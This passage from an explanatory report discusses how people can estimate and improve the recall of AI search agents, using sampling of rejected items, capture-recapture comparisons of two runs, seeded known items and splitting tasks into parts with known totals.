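One percent of the 7,000 rejects is 70 documents. If the agent found 100 relevant ones, recall could be as low as 100 out of 170, or 59%, even though the sample contained no misses. To be 95% confident that recall was at least 95%, the user would have to rule out six or more misses. That would take a sample of about 2,750 documents, or 39% of the rejects, with no misses in it.

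Sampling is therefore good at detecting a search that has gone badly wrong, but using it to show that a search for rare items is nearly complete takes a lot of checking. The user can find more misses with the same effort by sampling more heavily where they are likely, such as among documents that the agent almost accepted. Blair and Maron did a version of this because fewer than 2% of their documents were relevant to most requests. But a sample from only the likely places can't reveal misses elsewhere, so their recall figure was an upper limit.

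The method also needs a complete list of what the agent rejected. A company register provides one, but the open web doesn't. A web-searching agent could save every candidate it rejected, and checking a sample of those would show whether it was too strict. The sample wouldn't reveal companies the agent never found, which account for much of the missing results when recall is low.

### Comparing two runs

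Comparing two separate searches works even without a list of rejects. Suppose one run finds 80 correct items and another finds 75, with 60 in common. The second run found 60 of the first run's 80 items, which suggests that it finds about 75% of what exists. If its 75 items are 75% of the total, the total is

$$\frac{80 \times 75}{60} = 100$$

Together, the two runs found 95 different items, so about five are probably still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many of the next catch have marks.

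The calculation assumes that finding an item in one run doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. This is probably often false for agents. Suppose another 50 vacancies appear only on employers' websites, and both runs search only job boards. The estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 150, and 55 vacancies would be missing instead of five.

Two runs of the same agent are especially likely to share a blind spot like this. Kimi K2, for example, failed all 128 attempts on most WideSearch tasks. Using a different model, search engine or language for the second run should help, though both runs may still miss items that hardly anyone has written about. It is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. An estimate of 30 missing items is a reason to keep looking, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the list is complete.

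Wrong entries can instead make the estimate too high. If ten of the 80 items and ten of the 75 were wrong, and no wrong item appeared on both lists, the correct calculation would be 70 × 65 / 60, or about 76, instead of 100. Removing wrong entries before comparing the lists avoids this error.

Instead of using a second run, the user can write down some correct items beforehand and see how many the agent finds. Repke and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, which needs 15 known items for a recall target of 80%. An agent with 80% recall would find all 15 only 3.5% of the time, so finding them all is good evidence that recall is higher. For a target of 95%, the user would need 59 items by the same reasoning.

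This check takes little work if the user already knows the items, but those may be the well-known ones that any search would find. A random selection would be a fairer test, but it is harder to get. In Repke and colleagues' collections, people would have had to read an average of 300 randomly chosen records to find the first 15 relevant ones.

### Splitting a job into parts that people can check

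Omissions are easier to notice in a short list whose length is known. Someone who receives a list of 533 Taylor Swift concerts can't easily tell that three are missing. If the agent delivers the list one tour at a time, the user can compare the number of concerts in each part with the published number for that tour.

Splitting a job doesn't by itself make the agent more accurate. Suppose the agent divides the work into 20 parts and has an independent 85% chance of getting each one completely right. The chance that all 20 are right is 3.9%. If someone finds all the faulty parts and the agent redoes them with the same chance of success on each, the chance rises to 63%. A second round of checks and repairs raises it to 93%.

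The checks have to be good. If a single round catches only 80% of the faulty parts, the chance of a perfect result is 37% instead of 63%. The repairs also have to differ from the first attempt, since an agent that never looked for the right source may fail the same way again. Telling the agent what was wrong, or having a person redo the part, would help.

On WideSearch, dividing tasks among several agents hardly changed o3's success rate, but Web2BigTable completed far more tables once its main agent had learned instructions for dividing the work. How an agent splits a job may therefore matter more than whether it splits it. No person checked the parts in either experiment, so the case for adding human checks rests on the arithmetic above.

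The choice of parts affects what a person can check. Years, provinces and concert tours have clear boundaries, and official sources often give a total for each. Parts such as "large companies" and "small companies" are much less useful because nobody can say how many each should contain, and a medium-sized company may end up in both or neither. Some items may still fall between parts with clear boundaries, such as a one-off concert that belongs to no tour, so someone needs to search for these separately.

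A misread instruction can also cause the same error in every part of a task. If an agent counts hospitals as clinics, it will do so in all 50 states. A user could catch this with little extra work by having the agent finish one state first, then correcting the instructions before it starts the other 49.

It is less clear how well people repair an agent's list in practice. The human trial by Wong and colleagues comes closest to testing this, because participants could use AI assistants. But the paper doesn't report who used one or how, so we can't tell from the result whether starting from an agent's table helped.

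A direct test would give the same task to three groups. One would start from nothing, another from an agent's table, and the third from the same table with a record of where the agent had searched. Researchers would measure how long each group took and how complete its final table was. An agent's table should save time, but it might also lead people to stop too early. Blair and Maron's lawyers stopped at 20% recall after reading results that were mostly relevant, and a table of mostly correct rows could have the same effect.
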